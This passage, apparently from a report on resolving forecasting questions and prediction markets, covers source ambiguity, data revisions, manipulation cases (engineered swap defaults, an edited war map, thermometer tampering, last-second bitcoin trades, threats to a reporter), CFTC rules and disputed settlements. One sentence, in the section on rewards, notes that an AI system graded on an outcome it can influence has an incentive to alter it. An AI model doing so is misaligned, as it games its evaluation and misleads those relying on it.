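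The rule didn't specify what to do if its two sources disagreed. "Primary" suggests that the official result comes first, while "will also suffice" suggests that either source can settle the matter alone. Even on the second reading, a ruling for González required a consensus that he had won. Brazil, Mexico and Colombia had asked for detailed tallies, and the European Union had refused to recognize Maduro's victory without independent verification, but doubting Maduro's victory did not amount to reporting that González had won. The ruling probably matched how Venezuelans had voted, but it is much harder to reconcile with the contract.

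Two other platforms ruled for Maduro on the same election. Manifold's question resolved to the candidate the electoral council declared the winner, which left nothing to dispute but made the question less interesting, because the council was loyal to Maduro. Metaculus's question referred to the council's official results "or other credible sources", which was about as loose as Polymarket's wording, and its administrators followed the council.

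One commenter on the post thought that markets could live with ambiguous outcomes in 5% of cases, since traders can price in the risk, and put Polymarket's actual rate at 0.3% to 1%. The post's author replied that the ambiguous cases cluster in controversial events, where the public most needs a reliable source, while the markets that resolve cleanly tend to be those where everyone already agrees on the answer. The author has the better argument for people who read prices without trading, because someone who saw Maduro's odds fall from 95% to 57% could not tell whether new evidence about the votes had come out or traders had changed their minds about the resolver.

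Only some of Polymarket's later contracts on Venezuela clearly rank their sources. A 2026 contract on the scheduling of the next presidential election, reproduced in Accrue's *Venezuela presidential election scheduled by...?*, uses nearly the same clause as in 2024, including the word "however". Another, on who will lead the country at the end of 2026, sets a clear order. According to Struct, the government that the UN recognizes decides, and the resolver may turn to the UN and to credible reporting only if that government "does not clearly state" who is head of state. A false official statement would still determine the outcome under this rule, but traders can see that before they buy.

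### Missing and revised data

Sources more often fail because nobody published the required figure. An expert checked a sample of questions for Bosse and colleagues, and all three annulments in it happened for this reason. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting, sorted 50 questions that its resolver could not settle by the cause of the failure. In half of them, the data were unavailable, unstable or not detailed enough. In another 18%, the timing was wrong, for example because an event fell inside the window but the official figures came out after it closed. The resolver relied on news, so a patient human with access to the original databases would have settled some of these questions.

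Checking the source before the question opens prevents many of these failures. Bosse and colleagues had an agent confirm that the source existed, was free to read and contained the exact column the question needed. They also warned their agents against relying on reports that might never appear, such as in a question on whether worldwide AI investment would exceed $150 billion according to Gartner, McKinsey or a similar firm. Neither Gartner nor McKinsey has promised that figure, and a full-year figure would probably not be out by December 31. A monthly government table is safer, but it can still fail, as one did during the US government shutdown, and checking past editions would not have revealed that. The criteria need to state how long the resolver should wait for a late figure and what happens after that.

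Other sources publish an answer and then change it. In January 2012, Intrade, the sister exchange of TradeSports, had contracts on the Iowa Republican caucus that depended on the "officially declared winner" as reported by three independent and reliable media sources. The state party's chairman declared that Mitt Romney had won by eight votes, and Intrade paid those who had bet on Romney. The certified count then corrected some arithmetic errors and put Rick Santorum ahead by 34 votes. Intrade stood by its ruling because three outlets had reported a Romney win. The contract did not specify whether a declaration on the night counted or only a certified result, and in a race this close the winner depended on which one was used.

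Government agencies routinely revise official statistics. The US government publishes an estimate of how many jobs the economy added in a month, then revises it in each of the next two monthly reports. A question about "jobs added in March" therefore has at least three possible answers. The first release suits a market because traders get their money quickly and later revisions don't affect the result. The revised figure is closer to the truth, so it is better for judging whether someone understood the economy, if the evaluator can wait.

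Several of the questions that Bosse and colleagues published specify which version of the source counts. One uses the National Hurricane Center's count of named storms as it stood at 23:59 UTC on November 30, and another uses the December edition of a monthly crop report. Questions that rely on a web page should also specify the version, because the page may change before anyone checks it. When AI agents had to rule on whether a US transport department page had listed certain grants between October 15 and December 31, 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro relied on the current page, which had a "last updated" date inside the window. In some runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found copies saved during the period in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Such copies may not exist for every page, so it is safer for the question's drafter to save one at the deadline.

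### Proving that something did not happen

A resolver can confirm that an event happened from a single document, but to confirm that it didn't, they have to wait until the window closes and then rule out every way it could have happened. The second task is more common. About 71% of the questions from Bosse and colleagues resolved no, and Fan and colleagues report that 74% of Polymarket's settled yes-or-no markets did too.

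Finding nothing in a search is good evidence that an event didn't happen only if the search would have found it. If 30% of such events happen and a search finds 99% of those that do, an empty search leaves about a 0.4% chance that the event happened. If the search finds only half of them, the chance is still about 18%. A US attack on Greenland is like the first case, because the whole world would hear of it.

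The question about five Venezuela-related additions to the US sanctions list belongs in the second. Only additions made under either of two executive orders between October 15 and December 31, 2025 counted. Newspapers don't report every addition, and articles about an addition may omit the legal authority. The resolver can rule yes after finding five qualifying names, but to rule no it has to check the country and executive order for every addition in the window and find no more than four that qualify. The sanctions list contains that information, but in a searchable database that most AI agents could not operate.

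For such questions, the best source is a complete register, one that would have to include the event if it had occurred. Absence from the register then shows that the answer is no. A default of no, like Polymarket's, is only a partial substitute. It settles how to rule when there isn't enough evidence, but it also gives the resolver an incentive to stop looking early.

### Dating an event

For a market with a deadline, the resolver has to know when something happened as well as whether it did. Researchers who study how well prices predict events need dates too. Using the time of the ruling can mislead them because it also depends on how long any dispute lasts, even though the platform records it to the second. The Venezuelan market, for example, resolved more than a week after the election.

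That delay can make a market look far better at forecasting than it was. Fan and colleagues found that one day before the first report of a geopolitical event, the price was on the right side of 50% for only 56% of events. If they had counted back one day from rulings that came two days after the news, they would have measured prices set by traders who had already read it.

They instead gave an AI agent with Web access the rules of each market and asked for the earliest public report that satisfied them. The agent had to distinguish the time a page appeared from the time the event happened. If a news agency quoted an official, it had to look for the original statement. They ran every search twice, and the two runs agreed to within five minutes for only 47% of the first 200 events. A third search then chose between the answers or looked for an earlier report. Of 256 events, they dropped 47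 whose times still differed by more than six hours or failed a check, such as falling outside the market's window. They dropped one more because its question asked whether something would *not* happen, so there was no first report to find.

The remaining dates are accurate only to within hours. In 157 of 353 markets, the price settled near certainty before the report that the agent found, typically by three hours, so the searches probably missed some earlier reports. A first report is also different from the event itself, and the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale arose from that difference.

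### When the test goes out of date

Questions that stay open for years have a further problem, because the test they rely on may disappear or stop measuring what it once did. In January 2020 Metaculus opened a question on when the first "weakly general" AI system would be publicly known. A single system had to do four things:

1. reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest;
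2. score at least 90% on a demanding version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
3. reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

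The question could resolve through a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. It was still open in 2025.

The Loebner Prize last took place in 2019, so no winner could have settled the first condition. The words "of the type" let a similar test count, but they don't specify the length of the conversation or the skill of the judges, and a five-minute chat with volunteers is far easier to pass than an hour with experts. As for the SAT condition, models now handle school mathematics easily, but they learn from huge collections of Web text that almost certainly include more than ten SAT exams, and developers rarely disclose exactly what is in them. Few laboratories have much reason to run the Atari test under the stated limits.

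A system could therefore have all the abilities the author had in mind without anyone demonstrating that it met the conditions. Forecasters who gave a date had to predict both when AI would become capable enough and when somebody would test it on an old video game. The committee was a sensible precaution, since its members could judge from other evidence that a system would pass. It would have worked better with instructions on when to meet and what to do if nobody could check a condition any longer.

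### A checklist for choosing a source

1. Open the latest edition and find the exact figure or statement that the question will need.
2. Prefer a source that publishes on a schedule and for its own reasons, and check that it will publish before the ruling is due.
3. Where a no ruling is likely, look for a register complete enough that absence from it means something.
4. State which release or version counts, and save a copy at the deadline.
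5. Give each fallback a trigger and a date, and state which source wins if two of them conflict.
6. If news reports will decide, list the outlets, how many must agree, and whether they must report the fact itself.
7. For a question that will stay open for years, name a substitute test or the people who may choose one.
8. Consider whether anyone with money on the question could influence the source.

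## Preventing participants from altering the event or the record

Traders can influence some of the sources used to settle their bets. They can cause the event, tamper with whatever measures it, or pressure the person who reports it.

Whether any of this pays is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a trader holds N contracts that pay $1 each, and interfering would raise the chance of a favorable ruling by Δ. The expected gain is NΔ dollars. On the other side are the cost of interfering, C, and the penalty, F, multiplied by the chance d that someone catches the trader. Interference pays when

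NΔ > C + dF

Someone who holds 50,000 contracts that each pay $1 and can raise the chance of winning from 10% to 90% expects to gain $40,000. That is ample motive to heat a thermometer with a lighter, but far too little to fix a presidential election. The size of the market limits N, because every contract needs someone to take the other side and buying in bulk drives the price up. The formula leaves out people who interfere for fun or for political reasons.

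### Causing the event

The best-documented cases come from credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the company defaults. An industry panel, the Determinations Committee, rules on whether a default has occurred. Buyers don't have to own any of the debt, so they can profit from a default without taking a loss on the debt itself.

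In 2013 GSO Capital Partners, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, held swaps on Codere, a struggling Spanish gambling company. GSO agreed to provide financing that Codere badly needed if Codere paid the interest on some of its bonds late. Codere paid about two days after the grace period ended. The bondholders received their interest in full, but the committee ruled that Codere had defaulted. GSO reportedly made about €11 million, and Codere got its financing. The firms that had sold the swaps paid for this, although they had no part in the negotiation.

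Hovnanian, an American homebuilder, was keeping up with its debts, so its default took more arranging:

1. GSO bought swaps on Hovnanian's debt, reportedly covering more than $300 million.
2. It offered to refinance part of that debt on much better terms than the company could get elsewhere.
3. In return, a Hovnanian subsidiary bought $26 million of the group's own 8% notes, and Hovnanian agreed to skip the next interest payment on them. Six months' interest came to $1.04 million, just above the $1 million minimum for a missed payment under standard swap terms. Hovnanian would be defaulting on a debt to itself, and no outside lender would go unpaid.
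4. Hovnanian also issued bonds that paid only 5% and matured in 2040. Investors would value them at far less than their face value.

The low-interest bonds were meant to increase the payout. After a default, a swap pays the difference between the face value of the company's debt and its auction price. The auction price tends toward the price of the cheapest eligible bond, so $1 million of protection pays $50,000 if that bond is worth 95 cents on the dollar and $500,000 if it is worth 50 cents.

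Solus, a hedge fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian, sued in January 2018 but failed to get an injunction. In April, staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) warned that manufactured defaults might amount to market manipulation. They pointed out that swap prices are based on the premise that companies try to avoid defaulting. Hovnanian skipped the interest payment on May 1 anyway. At the end of the month GSO and Solus settled, Hovnanian made the payment within its grace period, and the swaps never paid out. No court ruled on whether the plan was legal.

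The International Swaps and Derivatives Association changed its standard definitions for these contracts in July 2019. Under the new terms, a missed payment counts as a default only if it results from or leads to a deterioration in the company's creditworthiness or finances. The association also changed how the contracts value bonds that a company issues well below face value, which makes a tactic like the 2040 bonds less useful.

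The new terms would probably have stopped the Hovnanian plan. The Codere case is less clear, because the company really was short of money, and a committee could have found that this partly caused its late payment. One drawback of the change is that the committee may now have to decide why interest was late, which is harder than checking whether it arrived on time.

Causing the event can be far easier than this. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had bet about $84,000 on which words would come up in an investor call held by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase on October 30, 2025. At the end of the call, Brian Armstrong, the company's chief executive, said he had been watching a prediction market on what Coinbase would say, then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking, and Web3".

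Armstrong treated it as a joke, and there is no sign that he profited. Still, he needed only a few seconds of a call he was already on to decide the outcome. A better source would not have helped the losing traders, because he did say the words and any transcript would show that.

### Corrupting the measurement

The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine. In November 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by November 15, and the answer depended on how the map showed a particular intersection. That night somebody edited the map to show a Russian advance there. The contract resolved yes, and the edit was gone by the next morning. The institute said the edit was unauthorized but did not publicly say who made it or whether that person had money on the contract.

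Saving a copy of the source at the deadline, normally good practice, would have preserved the false version here. Requiring the map to show the intersection under Russian control in two consecutive daily updates would have worked better. It would have delayed the ruling by a day, and whoever made the edit would have had to get it past colleagues during working hours.

Polymarket also lists contracts on the highest temperature in various cities. In April 2026, readings from a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris reportedly jumped on two days and then fell back, and the French weather service complained to the police about suspected tampering. A daily maximum is an especially poor statistic to bet on if anyone can get near the instrument, because a five-degree error lasting ten minutes can raise the maximum by as much as five degrees, but it raises a 24-hour average by only about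 0.03 degrees. Comparing the readings with those from a second station nearby would also expose most tampering of this kind.

### Five-minute bitcoin contracts

Financial prices are measurements too, and people can move them just by trading. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new one opens every five minutes, day and night. Someone who has bet on "up" can buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to push the price to at least its starting level.

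Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of this at Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Earlier, more reassuring research on manipulation concerned people who push the price of the contract itself. The paper cites a model by Hanson and Oprea (2009) in which such a manipulator can even make prices more accurate, because other traders profit by betting against the distortion. Betting against a manipulator is profitable only if the manipulator can't change the outcome, and in the bitcoin contracts the manipulator can.

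Dai and colleagues used the February 12 launch of Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract as a natural experiment. They compared trading around each five-minute mark before Polymarket had any short bitcoin contracts, after it introduced fifteen-minute and four-hour ones, and after the five-minute contract began. After the five-minute launch, the net flow of orders at Binance in the final ten seconds was about 50% higher than before any of the contracts existed. The increase was 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of windows where the contract was still close to even just before the end, so that a push in the price could decide the outcome, as in the rest. Within ten seconds after the close, about a quarter of the last-moment price move reversed in those near-even windows and a tenth in the others, whereas a move based on real news would be expected to last.

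They then flagged the 10% of windows with the most unusual bursts of late orders, about 1,600 in all. In ordinary windows, favorites with at least a 90% chance of winning, according to traders just before the close, lost 1% of the time. In flagged windows where the burst went against the favorite, the favorite lost 34% of the time. Flagged windows were more common overnight and at weekends, when fewer people trade and the same sum moves the price further.

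Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so the money can be traced to individual wallets (accounts identified by a code, not a name). About 243,000 wallets traded the contract, and Dai and colleagues identify 821 of them as probable manipulators. Those 821 wallets made $8.2 million in the flagged windows over two months, or about $5,000 per window, and broke even in the other windows. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the flagged windows.

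Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Picking the top tenth of windows would have produced the figure of 1,600 whether there had been much manipulation or none, so it is not a count of manipulated windows. Genuine last-second news would also bring a burst of orders and overturn favorites. Since Dai and colleagues chose the 821 wallets for having made money in the flagged windows, some were probably just lucky. The partial reversal of the price and the concentration of orders in close windows are harder to explain without manipulation.

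The most plausible innocent explanation is hedging, since a firm that has sold "up" contracts might buy bitcoin to offset its risk. Dai and colleagues reply that such a firm would build up its position over the five minutes and would have almost nothing to hedge once the result was nearly certain. They point out that the bursts came at the very end and overturned results that had looked nearly certain.

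In their theoretical model, the possibility of manipulation also hurts ordinary buyers of "up" contracts. Dealers in bitcoin can't tell a manipulator from an ordinary trader, so after anyone buys an "up" contract, they treat a late purchase of bitcoin as a possible attempt to push up the price and raise their own price by less. This makes "up" slightly less likely to win even when no manipulator is present, so ordinary buyers get worse odds than they think. The dealers' suspicion also limits the manipulator, who has to leave some windows unmanipulated to keep dealers from discounting every late order.

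Polymarket settled the contract on a figure from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges, rather than on Binance's price alone. This protects less than it appears to, because a manipulator does not have to move every exchange. Other traders profit from closing any price gap between exchanges, so a push on the largest one soon spreads to the rest. The three news networks in Polymarket's 2024 election contract were much better protection because each decided for itself when to call the race.

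One of the two remedies Dai and colleagues propose is a longer contract. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule, but the late rise in orders was only about 7%, and the price did not reverse afterwards. This is partly because bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price, so fewer contracts finish close to it. But if bitcoin's price behaves roughly like a random walk, tripling the time would reduce close finishes by only about 40%. The rest of the difference may come from manipulators giving up when pushing the price pays too rarely.

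The other remedy is to settle on an average price. Polymarket made this change in August 2026, a few weeks after the first version of the study appeared. From August 14, its five-minute contract used the average over the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push moves that average only a sixth as much as it would move a single final price. To get the same effect, a manipulator would have to push six times as hard or hold the price up for the whole minute, and either is expensive.

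The signs of manipulation largely disappeared after that. In the 79 days before the change, the same method had identified 921 wallets that made $7.4 million in flagged windows. In the 79 days after it, those wallets made $8,000. The wallets' luck running out would explain some of the drop, but not why the bursts of orders at Binance also faded. The manipulators didn't seem to have switched to spreading their orders over the full minute, either.

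### Pressuring the reporter

On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh, injuring no one. A Polymarket contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day had more than $14 million in trading, and a missile that Israel intercepted would not count. To win, traders who had bet "no" needed Fabian to report instead that only fragments of an intercepted missile had landed.

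They asked Fabian to correct the report, and when he stood by it, some of them threatened to kill him. He went to the police and wrote about the threats in his newspaper. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

Traders may be able to influence a contract that relies on "a consensus of credible reporting" by pressuring one or two journalists. The consensus is supposed to keep any single journalist from deciding the outcome, but only one or two may have checked where a particular missile landed, and other outlets repeat what they wrote. Traders can work out who those journalists are. Unlike an exchange's staff, a journalist has not agreed to settle anyone's bets, and may not know about the contract until traders start sending messages.

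A bribe to change one word in a minor story would be much harder to detect than a threat, because the reporter would have every reason to keep quiet and the correction would look routine. A drafter can make both bribes and threats less effective by avoiding questions that depend on a detail nobody else would bother to check. If the question were "Will an Iranian missile kill or injure anyone in Israel?", hospitals, the army and dozens of reporters would all have evidence about the answer.

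### Rewards that don't encourage sabotage

In *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009), Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo studied whether an organization can pay for honest forecasts without giving the forecasters a reason to do harm. One of their examples is a company that asks its employees whether a product will be released successfully.

Suppose the company pays each employee $1 minus the Brier score of their forecast. An employee who honestly says 50% will earn 75 cents whatever happens. If the same employee can secretly sabotage the release and then forecast 0%, the payment rises to $1, because the scoring rule pays more for a correct forecast made with certainty.

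The company can fix this by adding a $1 bonus for everyone if the release succeeds. If the true chance of success is q, an honest forecaster now expects to earn 1 − q(1 − q) + q, or 1 + q². This amount rises with q, so nobody gains by making success less likely. The employee who gives the release a 50% chance expects $1.25 and would expect only $1 after wrecking it. An honest forecast still has the highest expected payout, because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast. A smaller bonus is not enough. With a 50-cent bonus, an employee who thinks the release has a 20% chance expects to earn 94 cents and could still get $1 by making sure it fails.

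This is expensive because every forecaster who might do harm needs the bonus. Shi, Conitzer and Guo prove that, in the worst case, a scheme with this property costs the organization on the order of n times as much for n forecasters as one without it. A company with ten employees on a project may be able to afford that. A public exchange can't use such a scheme, because each winner's money comes from a loser and the two sides want opposite outcomes.

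*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014), an early version of work that Mithun Chakraborty and Sanmay Das published in 2016, models a market in which two people can trade on an outcome and then each take an action that helps decide it, much as members of Congress could trade on a vote before casting it. The second person might not trade. When that person is unlikely to trade, the price still reflects what the traders privately know. When that person is likely to trade, the two effectively collude, and the price provides no useful information.

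The model deliberately describes the worst case, in which two people fully determine the outcome. It fits a committee vote or a company's product launch quite well, but not a national election, where one voter hardly matters. It also suggests that a price can be useless even when nobody breaks a rule. An AI system that can act on the outcome it is graded on has a similar incentive to alter that outcome.

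### The US rules

CFTC-registered exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and they must monitor trading to prevent manipulation and disruption of the settlement process (Federal Register, 2026). The same notice cites a definition in the underlying statute that covers events "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract". A chief executive's choice of words would not meet that description if the executive were trading on it.

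In practice the exchange makes the first judgment. It can certify that its own contract complies, and the CFTC only has to receive the filing one business day before trading starts. That was manageable from 2006 to 2020, when exchanges listed an average of about five event contracts a year, but in 2025 they certified about 1,600.

In March 2026 the CFTC's staff issued an advisory that called for more suspicion of contracts that depend on one person or a small group, such as those on a referee's decisions, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. The staff also named bets on players' injuries, unsportsmanlike conduct and fights, as Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* explains. A player can arrange any of these in a moment without losing the match.

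The CFTC proposed a formal rule in June and approved a final version on December 4. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes how the rule works. The CFTC first decides whether a contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity. If it does, the CFTC weighs the risks of manipulation and inside information against benefits such as hedging, and it can ban the contract. A review must begin within 10 days of listing and can last up to 90 days. The rule treats broad sports results more favorably than single actions within a game, because single actions are easier to fix. The June proposal took the same approach, and Greenberg Traurig's *cftc proposes new rules for events contracts on prediction markets* lists final scores, tournament advancement and players' overall statistics among the contracts that the proposal would generally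 have permitted.

This makes sense for sports, but the test starts from a contract's subject rather than how easily someone could rig it. Temperatures and bitcoin prices are not obviously on the list of suspect activities, so the main protection for contracts on them is still the older duty to avoid anything readily susceptible to manipulation. The exchange that certifies compliance with this duty also earns fees from the trading. Dai and colleagues argue that contracts on asset prices raise the very concern this duty is meant to address.

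### Choosing a defense

Averaging over time has the best evidence behind it and costs almost nothing. It suits anything an instrument or a market measures continuously. CME Group, a large futures exchange, already settles its hourly event contracts on average prices over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Averaging doesn't help with one-off outcomes, such as whether Hovnanian paid its interest, because there is nothing to average.

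Using several sources works if they gather their evidence separately. Two thermometers a few miles apart provide a safeguard that ten newspapers relying on the same correspondent do not. Before adding a source, a drafter should find out where it gets its information.

Position limits reduce N. Suppose that heating a thermometer costs $200 and carries a one-in-ten chance of a $20,000 fine, for an expected cost of $2,200. If heating it would raise the chance of winning from 10% to 90%, a limit of 2,750 contracts per person removes the expected profit. However, limits this tight would drive away serious traders, and a determined cheat can recruit friends or open more accounts. The 821 wallets in the bitcoin study might belong to far fewer people. Limits work better when the exchange knows who its customers are. According to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026),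 a CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, under a reporting regime that starts on January 29, 2027. The data would also help investigators afterwards, which raises d.

Bans on insider trading target the people who can most easily interfere. The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets* reports that in June 2026 Kalshi began to require proof of employment from traders in sensitive markets. A mapmaker who can't trade has less reason to move the front line on a map. But an insider can still pass a tip to a cousin, and a ban doesn't stop outsiders like those who threatened Fabian. It also wouldn't have stopped Armstrong if he really had no money on the words.

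The last option, refusing to list the question, is the right choice when one person can easily decide the answer and few people need the forecast. Contracts on which words an executive will say meet both conditions. Refusing to list a contract on whether a town in Ukraine will fall is harder to justify, because the forecast could be useful to people who live there, and a two-day confirmation rule would have removed most of the problem. The five-minute bitcoin contract now seems fairly safe from last-minute attempts to move the price, but few people other than bettors seem to need the forecast.

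## Letting the platform or a committee decide

When honest readers disagree about what the criteria require, most forecasting sites and regulated exchanges leave the decision to the question's author, the platform's staff or a committee. Any of them can know the subject well and rule quickly, but each may also have a stake in the answer.

### Authors, staff and standing panels

Manifold has the simplest design. A question's author resolves it when they think the answer is known, choosing yes, no, a percentage in between, or cancellation. Authors may bet on their own questions. Anyone who objects can argue in the comments or report the ruling to the site's moderators, who can overturn it. Letting authors rule suits questions that nobody else could decide, such as whether the author will enjoy a novel, and because bets use play money, a dishonest ruling does the losers little harm. Metaculus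 lets authors rule only on private questions, which they can share with up to 19 other people and which don't count toward anyone's overall score.

On public Metaculus questions, an administrator compares the evidence with the criteria and follows the written text wherever a reasonable reading gives an answer. Forecasters who think a ruling is overdue can tag the administrators in a comment, at most once a week per question. Those who object to a ruling have to ask the same staff who made it to reconsider.

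At Kalshi, the operations staff refer unclear cases to the Outcome Review Committee, which is also part of the exchange. A customer who still objects can complain to the CFTC or sue.

The Determinations Committees, which rule on defaults for credit default swaps, are more independent of any single company. The swaps industry set them up in 2009, one for each region. Each has up to 15 voting members, ten from banks that deal in swaps and five from investment firms.

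1. Someone in the market submits a question, such as whether a company's late payment is a default, along with public evidence.
2. The committee discusses it and votes. A ruling on a default needs 80% of the votes, or 12 out of 15.
3. If neither side reaches 80%, the question goes to three outside reviewers. They can overturn a majority of more than 60% only if they are unanimous. Otherwise two of the three are enough.
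4. The ruling applies to practically every swap on that company's debt.

Members' firms may hold swaps on the company they are judging. The 80% rule limits the effect of this conflict of interest, because ten dealers voting together still need the votes of two investors.

The committee for Europe showed the value of expertise in 2012, when Greece was restructuring its debt. On March 1 it ruled unanimously that no default had occurred, because the credit default swaps required a loss that bound all the holders of a bond. The ruling looked absurd to many people, since Greece's private lenders had already agreed in principle to huge losses. Greece then used a new law to force the holdouts into the deal, and on March 9 the committee ruled, again unanimously, that the swaps should pay.

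| Design | Who hears an objection | Who has a stake | What the resolver publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold author | Moderators | The author, who may have bet | Whatever the author chooses to write |
| Metaculus staff | The same staff | Forecasters, through scores and sometimes prizes | The ruling, often with a comment |
| Kalshi staff and committee | The exchange, then the CFTC or a court | The exchange, through fees and an affiliate that trades | The ruling and payout, sometimes with a notice |
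| Credit committees | Outside reviewers, but only if the vote falls short of 80% | Members' firms, through their own swaps | Each member's vote, with reasons in some cases |

A trader who loses a 15–0 vote therefore has no appeal within the system.

### Khamenei leaving office

Around January 8, 2026, Kalshi opened a market titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", with separate contracts for several deadlines. Under the page's summary, the first contract would resolve yes if Khamenei "leaves office before March 1, 2026", according to the *Risch v Kalshi complaint* (2026), filed in one of two class actions that followed.

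Under an exception in the full rules, if a leader "leaves solely because they have died", the exchange would pay both sides according to the last price before the death. Kalshi has said that it does not offer markets that settle on death, so that nobody profits from a death. Khamenei was in his mid-eighties and the United States had a fleet near Iran, so the exception covered the most likely way for him to leave office.

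On February 28, US and Israeli strikes killed him. Kalshi posted on X that the odds of his being out had "surged to 68%" and kept the market open until 2:59 PM Eastern Time. It announced at 10:06 PM that it would apply the death rule.

Itay Golan held 1,436 yes shares in the April 1 contract, bought for about 40 cents each. Kalshi paid him 29 cents a share, or $416.44, instead of the $1,436 he would have received at $1 a share. The *Golan v Kalshi complaint* (2026), filed in New York on March 24, argues that Kalshi contradicted itself by telling him both that the contract had settled at 29 cents and that the price at 1:14 AM was 2 cents for yes. The two prices most likely belong to different contracts. Adam Risch, a plaintiff in the other suit, had paid 28 cents for April shares ten days earlier but only 6 cents for March shares on the day of the strikes, so 2 cents is a plausible overnight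 price for March. If so, the settlement was more consistent than the complaint suggests, but Kalshi explained it badly.

Kalshi's decision also moved money between traders. The "yes" and "no" payouts on a contract add up to $1, so when Golan got 29 cents instead of $1, whoever held the other side got 71 cents instead of nothing. An exchange that only matches buyers and sellers saves nothing by settling this way, although the Risch complaint describes a company avoiding its debts. Kalshi could have saved money if its affiliate Kalshi Trading, which trades on the exchange, held many "no" shares. Golan alleges that the affiliate took part in this market but doesn't say how much it held or on which side.

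Kalshi then paid compensation from its own funds. It refunded all fees and promised to pay the difference to anyone who had bought after the death at more than the settlement price. Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, announced on March 1 that no trader had a net loss after reimbursements. Some traders posted receipts that seemed to show losses, and an employee replied that the credits appeared separately in people's accounts. By Kalshi's account, a yes holder who had paid more than the settlement price recovered the loss but received none of the winnings.

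Kalshi seems to have applied its written rule correctly. The exception was in the contract terms Kalshi had filed with the CFTC, and Mansour said it had been in the published rules from the start. The plaintiffs' better argument is that ordinary customers never saw the exception. According to the Risch complaint, Kalshi added a prominent warning to the page only after the strikes had begun, and later conceded that its earlier disclosures were "grammatically ambiguous". In an email to customers that night, Kalshi called the rule clear but admitted that many of them had not fully understood it.

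Yonatan Gliksman, the other plaintiff in the Risch case, bought March shares for about 6 cents each at 2:51 PM. According to his own complaint, reports of Khamenei's death had been circulating for hours by then. If everyone trading had expected those shares to pay $1 on his death, they would hardly have been so cheap. Some sellers may have doubted the reports, but others had probably read the rules and were selling to people who hadn't.

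The Risch suit, filed in California on March 5, accuses Kalshi of breach of contract, fraud and violations of state consumer law. It cites $54 million in trading volume across all the deadlines, which is not the amount owed to traders. (Breen gives $21.7 million, perhaps for a single deadline.) Golan's suit proposes to represent people who bought either yes or no shares, which is strange because a yes ruling would have left the no side with nothing. A narrower alternative class covers only the yes side of the April contract. A third law firm, Lieff Cabraser, advertised its own inquiry in *Kalshi “Khamenei Out” Investigation*. Neither suit appears to have produced a decision on the merits by early December 2026.

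Kalshi's better-known court cases concern whether states can regulate its sports contracts as gambling, and federal appeals courts have split on the question, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Litigation Tracker*. If the states win, traders who dislike how Kalshi resolves a contract may also be able to complain to a state regulator.

On March 2 Kalshi filed an amendment adding the death rule to its general rulebook. Kalshi can now stop trading when it reasonably believes that a contract's main subject has died or is about to, and its Outcome Review Committee can set a fair value if necessary. The power to stop trading early would have been useful on February 28. A well-known trader called Domer suggested that Kalshi should also have cancelled every trade between the first attack and the halt, which would have protected late buyers like Gliksman without changing the terms earlier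 buyers had agreed to.

Other platforms avoided the problem by counting death as a way of leaving. PredictIt resolved yes on its contract on whether Khamenei would vacate his office by May 1, and Gemini, another regulated exchange, resolved no on its contracts on whether he would *remain* leader. Polymarket had no exception for death either, but its traders argued over whether credible reports had reached a consensus by the end of February 28. They had put more than $115 million into that contract, and nobody had received a payout as of March 3, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026). Kalshi had announced its decision about seven hours after halting trading.

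### Cardi B at the Super Bowl

In the Khamenei case, the facts were clear and a special rule applied. Three weeks earlier, Kalshi had used the same kind of settlement because it could not decide how to interpret the facts.

Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on who would perform in Bad Bunny's halftime show at the Super Bowl on February 8, 2026. The rapper Cardi B appeared on the set with several other celebrities. She danced and perhaps mouthed some of the words, but she had no microphone and no song of her own. She performed if the word covers anyone who dances in a show, but not if it covers only those with an act in it.

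Kalshi announced that the outcome was too ambiguous to resolve as yes or no and settled the market at the last price before trading stopped. Yes shares paid 26 cents and no shares 74 cents. On Polymarket, UMA's process produced a yes ruling, and yes shares paid $1.

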